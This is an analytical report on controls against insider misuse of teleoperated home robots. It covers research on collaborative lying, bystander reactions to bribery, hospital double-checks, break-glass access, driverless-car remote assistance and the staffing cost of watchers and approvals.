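Pairs who shared the profit equally lied more than people who worked alone. Paying the second player a fixed euro cut the reported matches by about half, but they were still two and a half times as common as honest reporting would produce. Some people therefore lied to benefit a partner even when they gained nothing themselves. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect.

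Lying by one player also seemed to encourage the other to lie. In the main version, five of the 20 first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with five of the other 15 partners. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison with 236 people in the United Kingdom and got similar results. Doubling the payments made no difference to the number of reported matches.

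The second player in this game acted as a business partner and had not been asked to check anything, and the lies cost only the experimenters money. Someone employed to protect a household would probably be less willing to go along with spying. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shared pay can undermine a second person, but it is weaker evidence of how often that would happen with a robot.

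An operator and a watcher don't usually both benefit from misuse. If an operator lingers over a resident's letter out of curiosity, the watcher gains nothing. But a burglar can bribe them both, and they may both enjoy a funny or intimate picture, as the groups of Tesla employees who passed around customers' recordings apparently did. A company can also accidentally give them a shared incentive if it pays a team bonus for completed calls, because both then benefit when the operator takes a shortcut through a closed bedroom and the watcher allows it.

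The company can pay watchers a fixed wage instead of a bonus based on how many calls the operators finish. It can also put watchers under a different manager, so that nobody has to report a member of their own team. Neither measure prevents outside bribes, but each removes a reason the company would otherwise give watchers to overlook misuse.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of research on joint lying that covers 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task. In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib describes dishonesty in groups as contagious, but says groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm others. This gives some hope for robots, because the person misuse would harm is often visible on camera. Leib suggests acting early on small acts of deceit and forgiving people who come forward about wrongdoing they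 took part in. A watcher who let one improper look pass could then report a later one without losing their job for having stayed silent.

Research on dishonesty has had failed replications, retracted papers and allegations of fabricated data, so any single percentage deserves less weight than results that several teams have found independently. For example, groups were more corrupt than individuals in both Schickora's experiment and the one by Bühren and colleagues.

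### Watchers who see misuse and do nothing

An observer with no stake in misuse may still not object to it. Guerra and Zhuravleva (2021), in *Do bystanders react to bribery?*, ran a bribery game with 256 participants at the University of Bologna. In each group of four, a citizen could bribe an official at the expense of other members of society. The fourth player, the monitor, saw what happened and lost nothing by it. Monitors could spend up to ten of their 50 tokens to punish the citizen and up to ten more to punish the official. Each token they spent took two from the person they punished.

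Monitors punished citizens for offering a bribe 53 percent of the time and officials for accepting one 54 percent of the time. In earlier cooperation games, 80 percent or more of bystanders punished people who took advantage of others.

The monitors' decisions to punish depended mostly on their own position. When the harm to others was low, doubling the corrupt players' profit raised the share of bribing citizens who were punished from 43 to 66 percent. Doubling the harm to the victims had no such effect. When the researchers asked another 42 people about the same situations, a large majority rated punishing bribery as very appropriate. People evidently approve of objecting more readily than they object themselves, so a training course that only teaches watchers that spying is wrong may achieve little.

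This result and Leib's observation that groups lie less when they believe others are harmed can both hold, because they concern different decisions. A person may refuse to hurt somebody but still be unwilling to pay to stop someone else from doing so.

A paid watcher should do better than Guerra and Zhuravleva's monitors, who had no duty to act and paid for every punishment out of their own earnings. But a paid watcher who steps in may still face an argument with a colleague, a form to fill in or a reputation for slowing down the work. In the experiment in *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), the monitor pays to report an attempted bribe, and the report has only a 50 percent chance of leading to a fine. That uncertainty is a further discouragement, and it is common in real workplaces. A stop button has an advantage over a complaint to a manager because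 it works at once and the watcher can see that it has worked.

Watchers will also often stop innocent sessions. Suppose every call in the example fleet had a watcher, and watchers stopped one innocent session in a hundred. That would be about 3,650 needless stops a year, compared with at most four justified ones. Watchers would soon learn that pressing the button is nearly always a mistake, and might hesitate when a stop was justified. The company should therefore make sure a mistaken stop causes little disruption. The robot could put down what it is holding and turn off the video, and the system could send the call to another operator without recording a fault against anyone.

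Operators also need to know that watchers intervene. In the Bologna experiment, 65 percent of the corrupt players believed that monitors would not punish them at all. The researchers withheld the monitors' decisions from the players, so punishing one bribe could not discourage the next. A robot company could tell its operators each month how many sessions watchers had stopped and why, leaving out the names.

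### Independent checks and primed checks

The best evidence on whether a second person pays attention comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. Double checking may still help, but hospitals had relied on it for years with little evidence of how well it worked.

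One explanation is that the second check is often not independent of the first. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose alone before comparing answers with the first nurse. In a primed check, the first nurse shows the syringe and says something like "five milligrams, all right?" The second nurse then has an answer in mind before looking and tends to see what confirms it.

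If each nurse misses one error in ten and the checks are independent, both nurses miss 1 error in 100. If the second nurse accepts the first nurse's answer without checking it half the time, both miss 5.5 in 100, and the second check catches only 45% of the errors the first nurse missed, instead of 90%.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1 percent), a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

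Where the hospital required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with one than without, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Where a double-check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 29 percent lower, a difference that chance is less likely to explain. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have decided is necessary. Nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

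The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence on how well independent checking works. It does show that people rarely check independently, even in a hospital that requires double-checking and with an observer present. A robot company should expect the same unless its software makes primed checks impossible.

The software could do this by asking the approver which rooms the task needs before revealing which rooms the operator requested. The approver would answer from the ticket and the robot's fault report, instead of responding to the usual prompt, "Operator 27 requests the kitchen and the bathroom. Approve?" If the approver picked only the kitchen and the operator had asked for both rooms, the system would refuse the bathroom. An approver who clicked without reading would often choose the wrong rooms, so the company would also learn who was not paying attention.

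By the same principle, someone watching a session live should see its permitted scope before it begins, but should not hear the operator explain their actions during it. An operator who says "just checking whether the cupboard is free" primes the watcher as effectively as a nurse who reads out the dose primes the colleague checking it.

### Organizations that add guards

Adding people can weaken a control even if each of them is competent. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites may make the sites less secure. He reasoned that each new guard may be an insider who helps the attackers, that guards may do less because they assume others are watching, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks.

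Adding a second watcher can bring no benefit if each becomes less careful because they rely on each other. Suppose a single watcher notices 90 percent of misuse. If a second one joins and each then notices only 60 percent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and notice 84 percent. The pair does worse than the single watcher if each notices less than about 68 percent. A company that wants two watchers should therefore give them separate jobs, for example by having one follow the robot's hands and the other its cameras.

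Managers' overconfidence may be a greater danger on a robot fleet. A company that has introduced live watching might decide that it can give operators access to bedrooms by default or stop updating its no-go zones. It would then be relying on a watcher, who would miss some violations, in place of limits that the robot enforced every time. Sagan supports his argument about organizations with cases instead of an experiment, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens. The company could guard against it by keeping the other limits fixed whenever it evaluates the use of a second person.

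An organization can also announce a two-person rule without implementing it properly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the NSA, leaked many of the agency's secret documents. In June of that year the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. Five years later, the NSA's inspector general publicly reported to Congress that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms.

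That finding concerns entry to rooms, while Alexander had spoken about what administrators could do on the network. It also shows only whether people followed the rule, not how much misuse the rule prevented. But the NSA had more money, more staff and a stronger reason to act than any robot company has. When a robot company announces that two people must approve an export of video, an outside reviewer should test whether the system blocks an export with only one approval.

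### From errors to intent

The hospital figures concern honest mistakes, so they don't apply directly to voyeurism. They could be too optimistic, because a nurse who has drawn up the wrong dose wants a colleague to find the mistake, while an operator who is spying can wait until the watcher looks away or invent an innocent reason to face the bed. The colleague can also check the dose against a prescription, but a watcher has no such standard for where a camera should point. The figures could also be too pessimistic, because an operator may behave better when watched, and deterrence can't prevent an honest mistake.

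How far the evidence carries over depends on which kind of insider the second person is supposed to stop.

The hospital studies apply well to careless operators. Approving a scope resembles checking a dose, because the approver compares the scope with a ticket as a nurse compares the dose with a prescription, and an honest operator welcomes the correction. The results suggest that a routine, primed approval will prevent few mistakes. Nurses also had better results with the checks they chose to do, which supports reserving the second person's approval for unusual requests.

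The bribery games are the closest match to the case of bribed operators, especially the games where the briber needs both people. Their percentages depend on the payments and come from students playing for small sums, so a company can't use them to predict its own rate of corruption. But the findings on talking and shared profit are about conditions that a company controls.

These findings apply poorly to a malicious operator who acts alone. A voyeur has no profit to share with the watcher and needs only a moment of inattention, not the watcher's agreement. Guerra and Zhuravleva's unaffected monitors are a closer comparison, but they saw every bribe clearly and had only to decide whether to act, whereas a watcher must first notice the misuse.

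None of these studies tests what happens when someone impersonates the operator, so they can't show whether a watcher would notice from the robot's movements that a stranger was driving it.

### A trial on a robot service

A robot company could quite easily measure the effect of a second person on errors by randomly assigning real calls to an operator alone or to an operator with a watcher. The watcher would see the simplified drawing of the room instead of video. The company would then count broken objects, wrong rooms and attempts to go outside the scope. If one call in a hundred contained an error and the watcher prevented half of these errors, the company would need about 4,700 calls in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The example fleet handles that many in a little over nine days, but the trial should run longer because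 calls by the same operator tend to resemble each other.

The same method fails for deliberate misuse. If misuse occurs in one call in 100,000, the company would need about 4.7 million calls in each group to detect a halving. That would take the example fleet about 26 years, even if every case came to light. A company that reports no misuse after six months of live watching has shown almost nothing about whether watching prevents misuse, because it would expect only about two cases in that time without watchers.

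To test whether watchers stop deliberate misuse, the company would have to stage sessions in model homes with actors. It would secretly instruct some operators to misuse the robot, for example by pausing with the camera on an actor in bed or turning over a bank statement. The trial would measure what share of these acts the watchers stopped, how many seconds they took, and how many innocent sessions they interrupted. Staged misuse should be rare and continue for months. Watchers who saw it in every tenth session would stay far more alert than in ordinary work, so the trial would overstate how well they normally perform.

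Such sessions measure detection but not deterrence, because the operators misbehave on instruction. To measure deterrence, the company could place something tempting in the model home, such as an open diary beside the dishes, and have ordinary operators do the chore. They would know from their contracts that some sessions are staged, but not which ones. The trial would compare how often they looked at the diary with and without a watcher. If they looked in 5 percent of sessions alone and 2.5 percent with a watcher, about 900 sessions in each group would be enough to show the difference. More would be needed if a few operators accounted for most of the looks.

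The comparison should also include cheaper alternatives to a live watcher. One group could have software that stops the robot when it acts outside its scope, and another could be warned that a reviewer will check a random sample of sessions the next day. If either worked as well as a live watcher, there would be no reason to admit a second person to the session.

Within the watched group, the company could vary the conditions that mattered in the laboratory: whether pairs stay together for a month or change every session, whether they can talk, and how the watchers are paid. Half of the watchers would share the operators' bonus for completed calls, and the rest would receive a fixed wage. In a few staged sessions, the operator would ask the watcher for a favour, such as "I know her, give me a minute". The company would count how many watchers pressed the button, how many only looked away,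 and how many reported the request afterwards.

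## Emergency access: giving help that cannot wait for approval

Requiring approval for remote access protects a home, but it can delay help when someone is hurt. Emergency access lets an operator bypass normal approval when waiting would cause harm, and each use is recorded and reviewed afterwards. Hospitals usually call it break-glass access, a name that *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* traces to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm.

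### Four calls for help

Suppose the example fleet needs 5 seconds to connect an available operator. An owner with a phone in hand takes another 60 seconds to approve the session, and a second approver takes 30 more. The table compares these delays with the time before someone is likely to get hurt. All the figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

| Call for help | Time before harm | Operator alone (5 seconds) | With the owner's approval (65 seconds) | With a second approver too (95 seconds) |
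|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stuck on a rug | 30 minutes | In time | In time | In time |
| Robot losing its grip on a hot pan | 60 seconds | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Robot fallen against a child | 3 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Resident lying on the floor | 5 minutes | In time | In time, if the owner can answer | In time, if the owner can answer |

An operator can wait for every approval before helping a robot stuck on a rug, unless the robot is blocking a wheelchair or the only way out. If a robot is holding a hot pan, there is time to bring in an operator but not to wait for approval from the owner, who may be on another call.

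A robot that falls on a child has to detect the contact and take its weight off the child without waiting for anyone outside the home. An operator can help a few seconds later, when the robot has to get up without hitting anyone. Goldberg, who worries about robots thrashing as they rise, told CBS News, "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby."

A 95-second wait seems short enough for a resident lying on the floor, unless that resident is the owner who must approve the request. If the owner's phone is in another room, the request would go unanswered until it expired.

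Emergency access is useful when an operator has only seconds or minutes to act, or when the person who should approve access can't answer. It isn't needed for a stuck robot, and it comes too late to help in the first moments of a fall.

### Optimistic security

Dean Povey, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, made an early case for this kind of access under the name "optimistic security". Zurko (1999), in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, reports that he began his talk with the example of a hospital on a stormy night, when the only bridge to it is down. The night staff need information they can't normally open, and a patient dies because the computer denies them access.

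Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, argued that security systems rarely account for the risk of denying access. He divided user actions into legitimate, questionable and dangerous. A conventional system allows only legitimate actions. An optimistic one also allows questionable actions, records them, and lets an administrator undo them. In his example, an employee with a deadline repairs the printer's settings because the administrator isn't there.

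Povey's scheme depends on most users being honest, on questionable actions being rare, and on the administrator being able to repair the damage. The last condition doesn't hold in a home. An administrator can restore a printer's settings, but if an operator sees a resident undressed, nobody can undo that. Povey preferred strict controls for financial systems, where he thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits of optimism. A robot company can borrow his idea of granting access at once, but it has to limit in advance what the operator can do.

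If the storm had cut the internet connection as well as the bridge, a robot's operator could have done nothing, so the robot needs a safe response it can carry out without an operator.

*How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes a working design for Hospital S. João in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used a shared record system every day. Doctors could open every patient's record, but only appointed doctors could see sensitive results, such as HIV tests. A doctor who requested forbidden information got a warning that the system would record everything that followed. The screen froze until the doctor gave up or agreed and chose a reason. The software then automatically notified the doctor's superior.

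This was stricter than the hospital's informal practice, in which staff walked into the records room and read whatever was there. But the hospital had not yet fully implemented the scheme, so the paper reports no results. Ferreira and colleagues worried that managers would receive too many notices and stop reading them.

### How exceptions became routine in Norwegian hospitals

Hospitals in central Norway used a record system with an override for access that staff needed but the ordinary rules had not foreseen. Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the override logs in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. In one month, 43 percent of the system's 12,258 users used the override at least once. Together they used it more than 295,000 times and opened the records of about 54 percent of 99,352 patients. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that the overrides were too frequent and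 widespread to count as exceptions. The log was also too large, and the reasons in it too uninformative, for a useful audit.

The electronic patient record system had a separate override for real emergencies, which staff rarely used. In the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) reports that the general override accounted for 17 percent of all record views at eight hospitals, while staff used the emergency override in only 67 cases that month. Hystad also gives 54,096 uses of the general override, but that is probably the number of patients, since it equals 54 percent of 99,352.

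The difference between the two overrides matters more than either number. Norwegian staff used the general override, rather than inventing emergencies, because patients moved between departments and diagnoses changed, and the ordinary rules did not adjust quickly enough. An operator who needs emergency access to put a serving bowl in an unmarked cupboard would have the same problem. The remedy is to fix the ordinary scope, or let the operator quickly ask the owner for permission, and reserve emergency access for danger.

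Hystad's later evidence suggests that the habit is hard to break. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15 percent of opened documents, and a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose the reason they gave. The staff and system administrators Hystad surveyed still reported needing frequent overrides to keep patients safe, and said that nobody followed up the logs systematically. Sørlandet Hospital, which introduced a newer system in 2012, gave its staff wider access than it had wanted, partly because staff found the overrides cumbersome. Too many exceptions can therefore push an organization back towards the broad permissions it was trying to remove.

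If one call in 1,000 is a real emergency and each review takes 20 minutes, the example fleet would need one review a day. If operators instead used emergency access on 17 percent of calls, as Norwegian staff used the general override, there would be 170 reviews a day, taking 57 hours, and the company would almost certainly start to skim them.

### Whether safety requires broad standing access

An engineer who worries about accidents might prefer to give every operator permanent access to every robot, so that operators could immediately enter any home and use any sensor or movement. The engineer might argue that some help can't wait, that nobody can predict what it will require, and that refusing access in an emergency could lead to a death, while an unnecessary look into a kitchen does little harm.

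Some help can't wait for approval, as the hot pan shows, but a company can partly predict what that help will require. In most emergencies an operator can look, speak, listen, move the robot a little and call for help, and the company can list those actions in advance. Needs are harder to predict in a hospital, where any line of a patient's record may turn out to matter. Hystad notes that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, whereas health care allows it. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, likewise puts the availability of information before privacy in a crisis.

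Even if an emergency required everything the robot can do, operators would not need that access beforehand. People cause most of the delay in the table, while a server can issue a credential in a fraction of a second once the robot reports a fall. The need for speed is therefore a reason to skip human approvals, but not to give operators standing access when nothing has happened.

A better argument for standing access is that an operator might notice something the robot has missed, such as a resident who collapsed quietly behind the sofa. But this only helps if an operator is looking, and operators have little time to look. In the example fleet, about four of the 14 operators on duty are free at any time. If they spent all their free time checking on the 1,000 homes, each home would get 2.4 minutes of attention in a ten-hour day. A resident who is likely to fall would be much safer with an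 alarm button that opens an urgent ticket. A household that wants continuous monitoring could choose and pay for that service, with the agreement of the person on camera.

The comparison of harms also covers only emergencies. Granting access does less harm than refusing it when a resident really is on the floor, but standing access would apply the rest of the time too. At five minutes each, the fleet's 365 emergencies a year need only about 30 operator-home-hours. Standing access would allow 960,000 every day, so nearly all of the risk would fall on homes where no one needed help.

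### Stopping, setting down and lying down

Operators need even less access if the robot can make itself safe. A robot might stop, put down what it is holding or move away from a person without waiting for anyone. Tau's safety mode, in which the robot lies down on the floor, is a version of this. Koch describes a technician triggering it, so it depends on a person paying attention and on a working connection. The robot should also be able to start this mode on its own.

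Lying down is a sensible response to many faults, because a robot on the floor can't fall any further, but not when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil or standing over a crawling baby. Stopping a robot by cutting its power can also be dangerous, because a two-legged robot needs power to balance and would topple if it lost power in the middle of a step.

| Situation | Danger of stopping at once | What the robot could do alone | What an operator might add |
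|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a hot pan | The grip weakens and the pan spills | Lower the pan onto the nearest clear, heat-resistant surface | Choose a different surface |
| Lying against a child | The weight stays on the child | Relax the joints that press on the child and shift the weight away | Tell an adult where to lift |
| In the middle of a step | The robot falls | Finish the step, then crouch | Confirm that the floor is clear |
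| Standing in a doorway during a fire | The robot blocks the way out | Move to a spot against the wall that the owner chose during setup | Pick the side nobody is using |
| Gripping someone's sleeve or hair | The person can't get free | Open the hand slowly | Ask whether the person is free |

These responses are harder to build than a stop button because the robot has to detect that the object in its hand is hot or that the soft thing under its arm is a child, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it misidentifies a child as a cushion, it may push in the wrong direction. A company would need to test every response with dummies before sending robots into homes, and an operator should be able to interrupt a response that is going badly.

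An emergency session could then give the operator only six movement commands: hold still, put the object down, open the hand, step back half a metre, crouch, and lie down. The robot would use its own sensors to carry out each movement and would refuse any that would hit somebody. The operator could also see the robot's immediate surroundings, speak, listen and call an ambulance, but could not drive the robot through the home or move its arms freely.

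Delay is another reason to send short commands, such as "put the pan down", instead of steering the robot's hand by eye. If the operator's picture is a quarter of a second old and the hand moves at half a metre a second, the hand is already 12.5 centimetres from where it appears to be, and an operator steering a pan could miss the worktop. When the operator sends a command instead, the robot guides the pan through the last few centimetres using its own sensors, which don't have that delay.

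Some emergencies won't fit the list, such as a fall in a bathroom that is closed to the robot or smoke from a room that nobody has marked. The operator should then be able to add one room to the session after choosing a reason, and the robot should announce the change aloud. How often operators would need to do this is unknown, so the claim that most urgent help needs little access is plausible but unproven. A company could test the claim by recording, in its first few hundred emergencies, which commands operators use and how often they have to add a room.

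### How driverless cars ask for help

Driverless cars are the best working example of a machine that makes itself safe and then requests advice from a person. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's remote staff can't steer, brake or accelerate the trucks.

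Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, described a similar division of work in its letter to Markey. It said that staff do not watch cars continuously. A car that meets something ambiguous sends a request to whoever is free and certified to answer it, and keeps driving itself. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives. It can reject the advice, and it is designed to pull over if it can't keep a stable connection. After answering, the person returns to a common pool, which is close to the random assignment that a robot fleet needs.

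Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 cars. The example fleet has one for 71 homes, and Tau has one for each robot. Waymo revealed at a Senate hearing that February that it had remote staff in the Philippines. According to its letter, about half work there and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from abroad. A specially trained American team handles collisions and talks to the police. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at two miles an hour, but Waymo says nobody has used this outside training.

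Tesla allows its operators more control, in stages. According to its letter, they can't connect to cars at will, because the company's software assigns each connection. If all other measures fail, an operator may drive a car directly, starting from a standstill and going no faster than ten miles an hour. A home robot's operator could follow the same order, giving advice first, then fixed commands, and taking direct control only when those fail.

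The companies' accounts warrant caution. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. It also cited a federal accident investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong advice. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. A home robot that can refuse dangerous commands will presumably sometimes fail to do so too.

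Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction between advising and driving, and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He would judge the car and its assistant by whether they are acceptably safe together. That standard is also fair for home robots, since a parent whose child is hurt won't care whether the operator gave advice or a command.

The comparison with Waymo is also limited because a car can usually reach safety without help by slowing down and pulling over, whereas a home robot has no single manoeuvre that is safe around hot oil, children and staircases alike. By some accounts Tau's operators drive the robot throughout the visit, so the company would have to automate much more before its staff could work like Waymo's. Until then, a narrow command set could only supplement the operator's normal controls.

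### A narrow emergency session

Suppose the robot in home 614 finds a resident on the kitchen floor who doesn't answer when it speaks. It opens an urgent ticket and attaches the measurements that led to it. The server picks a free operator at random and issues a credential that lasts three minutes. The robot skips the owner's approval, and nobody waits for a second approver, in line with NIST's older exception for immediate dangers.

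The robot announces that an operator is connecting, and the operator sees the kitchen and speaks to the resident. People normally appear as outlines on the operator's screen, but the operator may need to see whether the resident is breathing, so only she appears unfiltered. If she needs an ambulance, the company's software sends the address to the emergency services without showing it to the operator. The dispatcher could also receive a single-use code that makes the robot open the front door for the crew, so the operator never decides whom to let in.

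When an emergency session starts, the owner and a second contact whom the resident has chosen get a message with the reason and the time. The second contact is included because the owner may be unconscious, asleep or the cause of the injury. Anyone in the home may order the operator out at other times, and a violent partner could try to do so during an emergency. The robot should then turn off the video, but the operator should still be able to send an ambulance.

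Access ends after three minutes unless the robot still detects the emergency or the operator gives a reason to continue. Three minutes is an invented figure, and the right limit depends on how long real emergencies last. The limit matters because without one, an operator could keep watching the home for an hour without having to justify it. The operator disconnects when the crew arrives.

Within a day, the session is reviewed by someone who took no part in it and does not work on the operator's team. The reviewer decides whether the emergency was real, mistaken or invented, and whether an ordinary ticket would have been enough. The owner should see the result. If many emergency sessions turn out to be ordinary work, the company should change its normal scopes before operators get used to relying on emergency access.

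The review has to catch misuse without deterring operators from helping. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys in which 5.1 and 14.7 percent of respondents said that logging had kept them from reading information they should have read. An operator who hesitates to help an unconscious resident for fear of an inquiry would do more harm than one who raises a false alarm. The company should promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes, and the robot should start most emergency sessions itself, so that operators rarely have to decide whether to start one.

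### Faked emergencies

Emergency access attracts insiders because it doesn't require the owner's approval. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* points out that everyone trained for medical emergencies can open confidential data, even without a medical reason. An operator unloading a dishwasher could ask to enter the bedroom, falsely claiming to have seen a foot behind the door. An engineer could fake a robot's fall alarm by sending it from the company's server. A more careful operator could trigger a real alarm by steering the robot off balance beside the bedroom.

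The robot's own data can expose a false emergency report. When a robot falls, its motion sensors record a sudden tilt and a sharp impact, and its joints record unusual loads. If the ticket reports a fall but the data show that the robot stood upright at the dishwasher throughout, the report is false. The robot should sign and number these measurements before the session starts, so that an alarm created on a server lacks a valid signature. An engineer who controls the robot's software could still forge the signature.

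If the operator caused an alarm, its measurements will still be genuine, so the reviewer needs to see the operator's commands from the 30 seconds before the alarm. A record like the one Tau keeps would show whether the robot slipped on a wet floor or the operator leaned it over the edge of a step.

An operator's report of a foot behind a door is harder to check, because a person lying still leaves no trace in the robot's motion sensors. The robot could save the last 30 seconds of what the operator saw, for the reviewer only. If the recording shows no foot, and nothing that looks like one, the operator should have to explain the report. The company shouldn't block the session for lack of sensor data, since some of these reports will be true. It should send the robot in with the narrow set of commands and review the case before others.

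Software can help choose which cases to review. Hasel Mehri, Wester and colleagues (2023) built profiles of individual users' normal behaviour from a hospital's access logs and raised an alert when a request departed from them. Hystad describes an earlier pilot in Oslo that scored about 7.3 million record look-ups for suspicious patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number, but we can't tell from it how many improper look-ups the software missed. The method suits ordinary sessions better than emergencies, because every emergency departs from an operator's normal behaviour.

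A simpler method is to count the emergencies each operator handles. With 365 emergencies a year and 40 operators, the average would be about nine each. If emergencies fell on operators by chance, the probability that a given operator would have 25 or more in a year is about 1 in 90,000. Such a count wouldn't prove misconduct, since the operator might work the shifts when frail residents get up or take the most difficult chores. But the reviewer would have good reason to check what the operator was doing just before each alarm.

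## What the controls cost in staff and delay

Besides the expense of building them, access controls can add seconds to each call, require more people on duty, remove an operator who knows the home, and leave some jobs undone because nobody approved them in time. The table shows which control causes each of these problems.

| Control | Main cost | Smaller costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope enforced by the robot | Engineering, done once | Jobs abandoned because an object is out of scope; longer calls if a filter hides useful detail |
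| Just-in-time sessions | Engineering, done once | Short interruptions for renewals |
| Owner's approval | About a minute a call | Jobs abandoned when the owner doesn't answer |
| Blind assignment | Lost familiarity with the home | Longer calls while a newcomer looks for things |
| Separation of duties | Extra people at a small company | Slower changes to software and rules |
| Second approver | About 30 seconds on each call that needs one | A little staff time |
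| Live watcher | Extra people | Longer queues if the company doesn't hire them |
| Emergency access | Staff time to review each use | Engineering, done once |

Engineering gets cheaper per home as a fleet grows. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and the company spreads the cost of one year's work over three years, each home's share is $5.56 a month in a fleet of 1,000 homes and 56 cents in a fleet of 10,000. The cost of watchers per home barely falls, because ten times as many calls need nearly ten times as many people.

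### How long a robot waits for an operator

The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a caller has to wait because every operator is busy. Its only inputs are the number of operators on duty, c, and the load, a, which is the average number of operators that the calls keep busy. In the example fleet, c is 14 and a is 10, because there are 100 calls an hour and each lasts a tenth of an hour.

F = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

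C = F / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + F)

c! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to c. Each term in the sum is the relative weight of one situation, such as exactly three operators being busy. F is the total weight of every situation in which all the operators are busy, so C is the share of calls that arrive when no operator is free. For the example fleet, F is about 4,015 and the other terms add up to about 19,041, which makes C about 17 percent.

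The mean wait is C × s / (c − a), where s is the average call length. If calls average 360 seconds, the mean wait is 0.174 × 360 / 4, or about 16 seconds. Most robots reach an operator at once, and the rest wait 90 seconds on average.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that nobody gives up. In real households, the rate of calls varies. If it rose to 130 an hour around dinner and stayed there, the mean wait with 14 operators would exceed four minutes. Residents would also give up and take the glass out themselves, which shortens the queue. A company that looks only at its average wait could therefore mistake abandoned calls for better service.

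### Adding a second person to the queue

If a second person watches 20 percent of calls from start to finish, the load rises from 10 to 12. With the same 14 people on duty, the mean wait rises from 16 to 87 seconds. Adding two more people cuts the wait to about 18 seconds.

| Arrangement | Load | People on duty | Mean wait | Extra wages per home per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator on every call | 10 | 14 | 16 seconds | None |
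| Watcher on 20 percent of calls | 12 | 14 | 87 seconds | None |
| Watcher on 20 percent of calls | 12 | 16 | 18 seconds | $16–22 |
| Watcher on every call | 20 | 25 | 15 seconds | $90–123 |

The wages come from 1X's job advertisement *Operator, Data Collection (Day Shift)*, which offers $27 to $37 an hour in San Carlos, California. Operators start in the company's own test spaces and later work in customers' homes as well. The figures exclude benefits and payroll taxes. A watcher on every call would cost 18 to 25 percent of NEO's $499 monthly subscription.

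These figures underestimate the waits because the model counts the second person as answering a separate call, when both people have to be free at the same time. If one operator is free and the other 13 are busy, the next one becomes free after about 28 seconds on average. Until then, the free operator either sits idle or takes another call, which leaves the first robot waiting for two people again.

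An approver who only reads the ticket takes far less staff time than one who watches the call. If 20 percent of calls need approval and each approval takes 30 seconds, the average call gets six seconds longer and the mean wait rises from 16 to about 18 seconds. The approvals take up a sixth of one person's time, while watching the same calls takes two people full-time.

The order of the steps also affects the wait. If the server picks an operator first, and the operator waits a minute while the owner finds the phone, each call occupies an operator for seven minutes instead of six. With 14 operators, the mean wait rises to about 75 seconds, on top of the owner's minute. If the server asks the owner before picking an operator, the queue is unchanged.

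Privacy filters can have a similar effect. A filter that made calls 10 percent longer would raise the mean wait to about 40 seconds, and the company would need one more person on duty to bring it back to 19 seconds. A company testing a filter should therefore time the operators as well as count their mistakes.

### What small pools do to waiting times

Dividing operators into groups lengthens waits even if the total number of operators stays the same, because one group may have a queue while operators in another are idle. The next table splits the example fleet's 14 operators and its calls equally among groups.

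| Groups | Operators in each | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 7 | 58 seconds |
| 7 | 2 | 6 minutes 15 seconds |
| 14 | 1 | 15 minutes |

The last row shows the delay if only one familiar operator may answer. The resident would know who was connecting, but the robot would wait a quarter of an hour on average. A small team with a backup from the general pool would respond much faster, although the operator would sometimes be a stranger.

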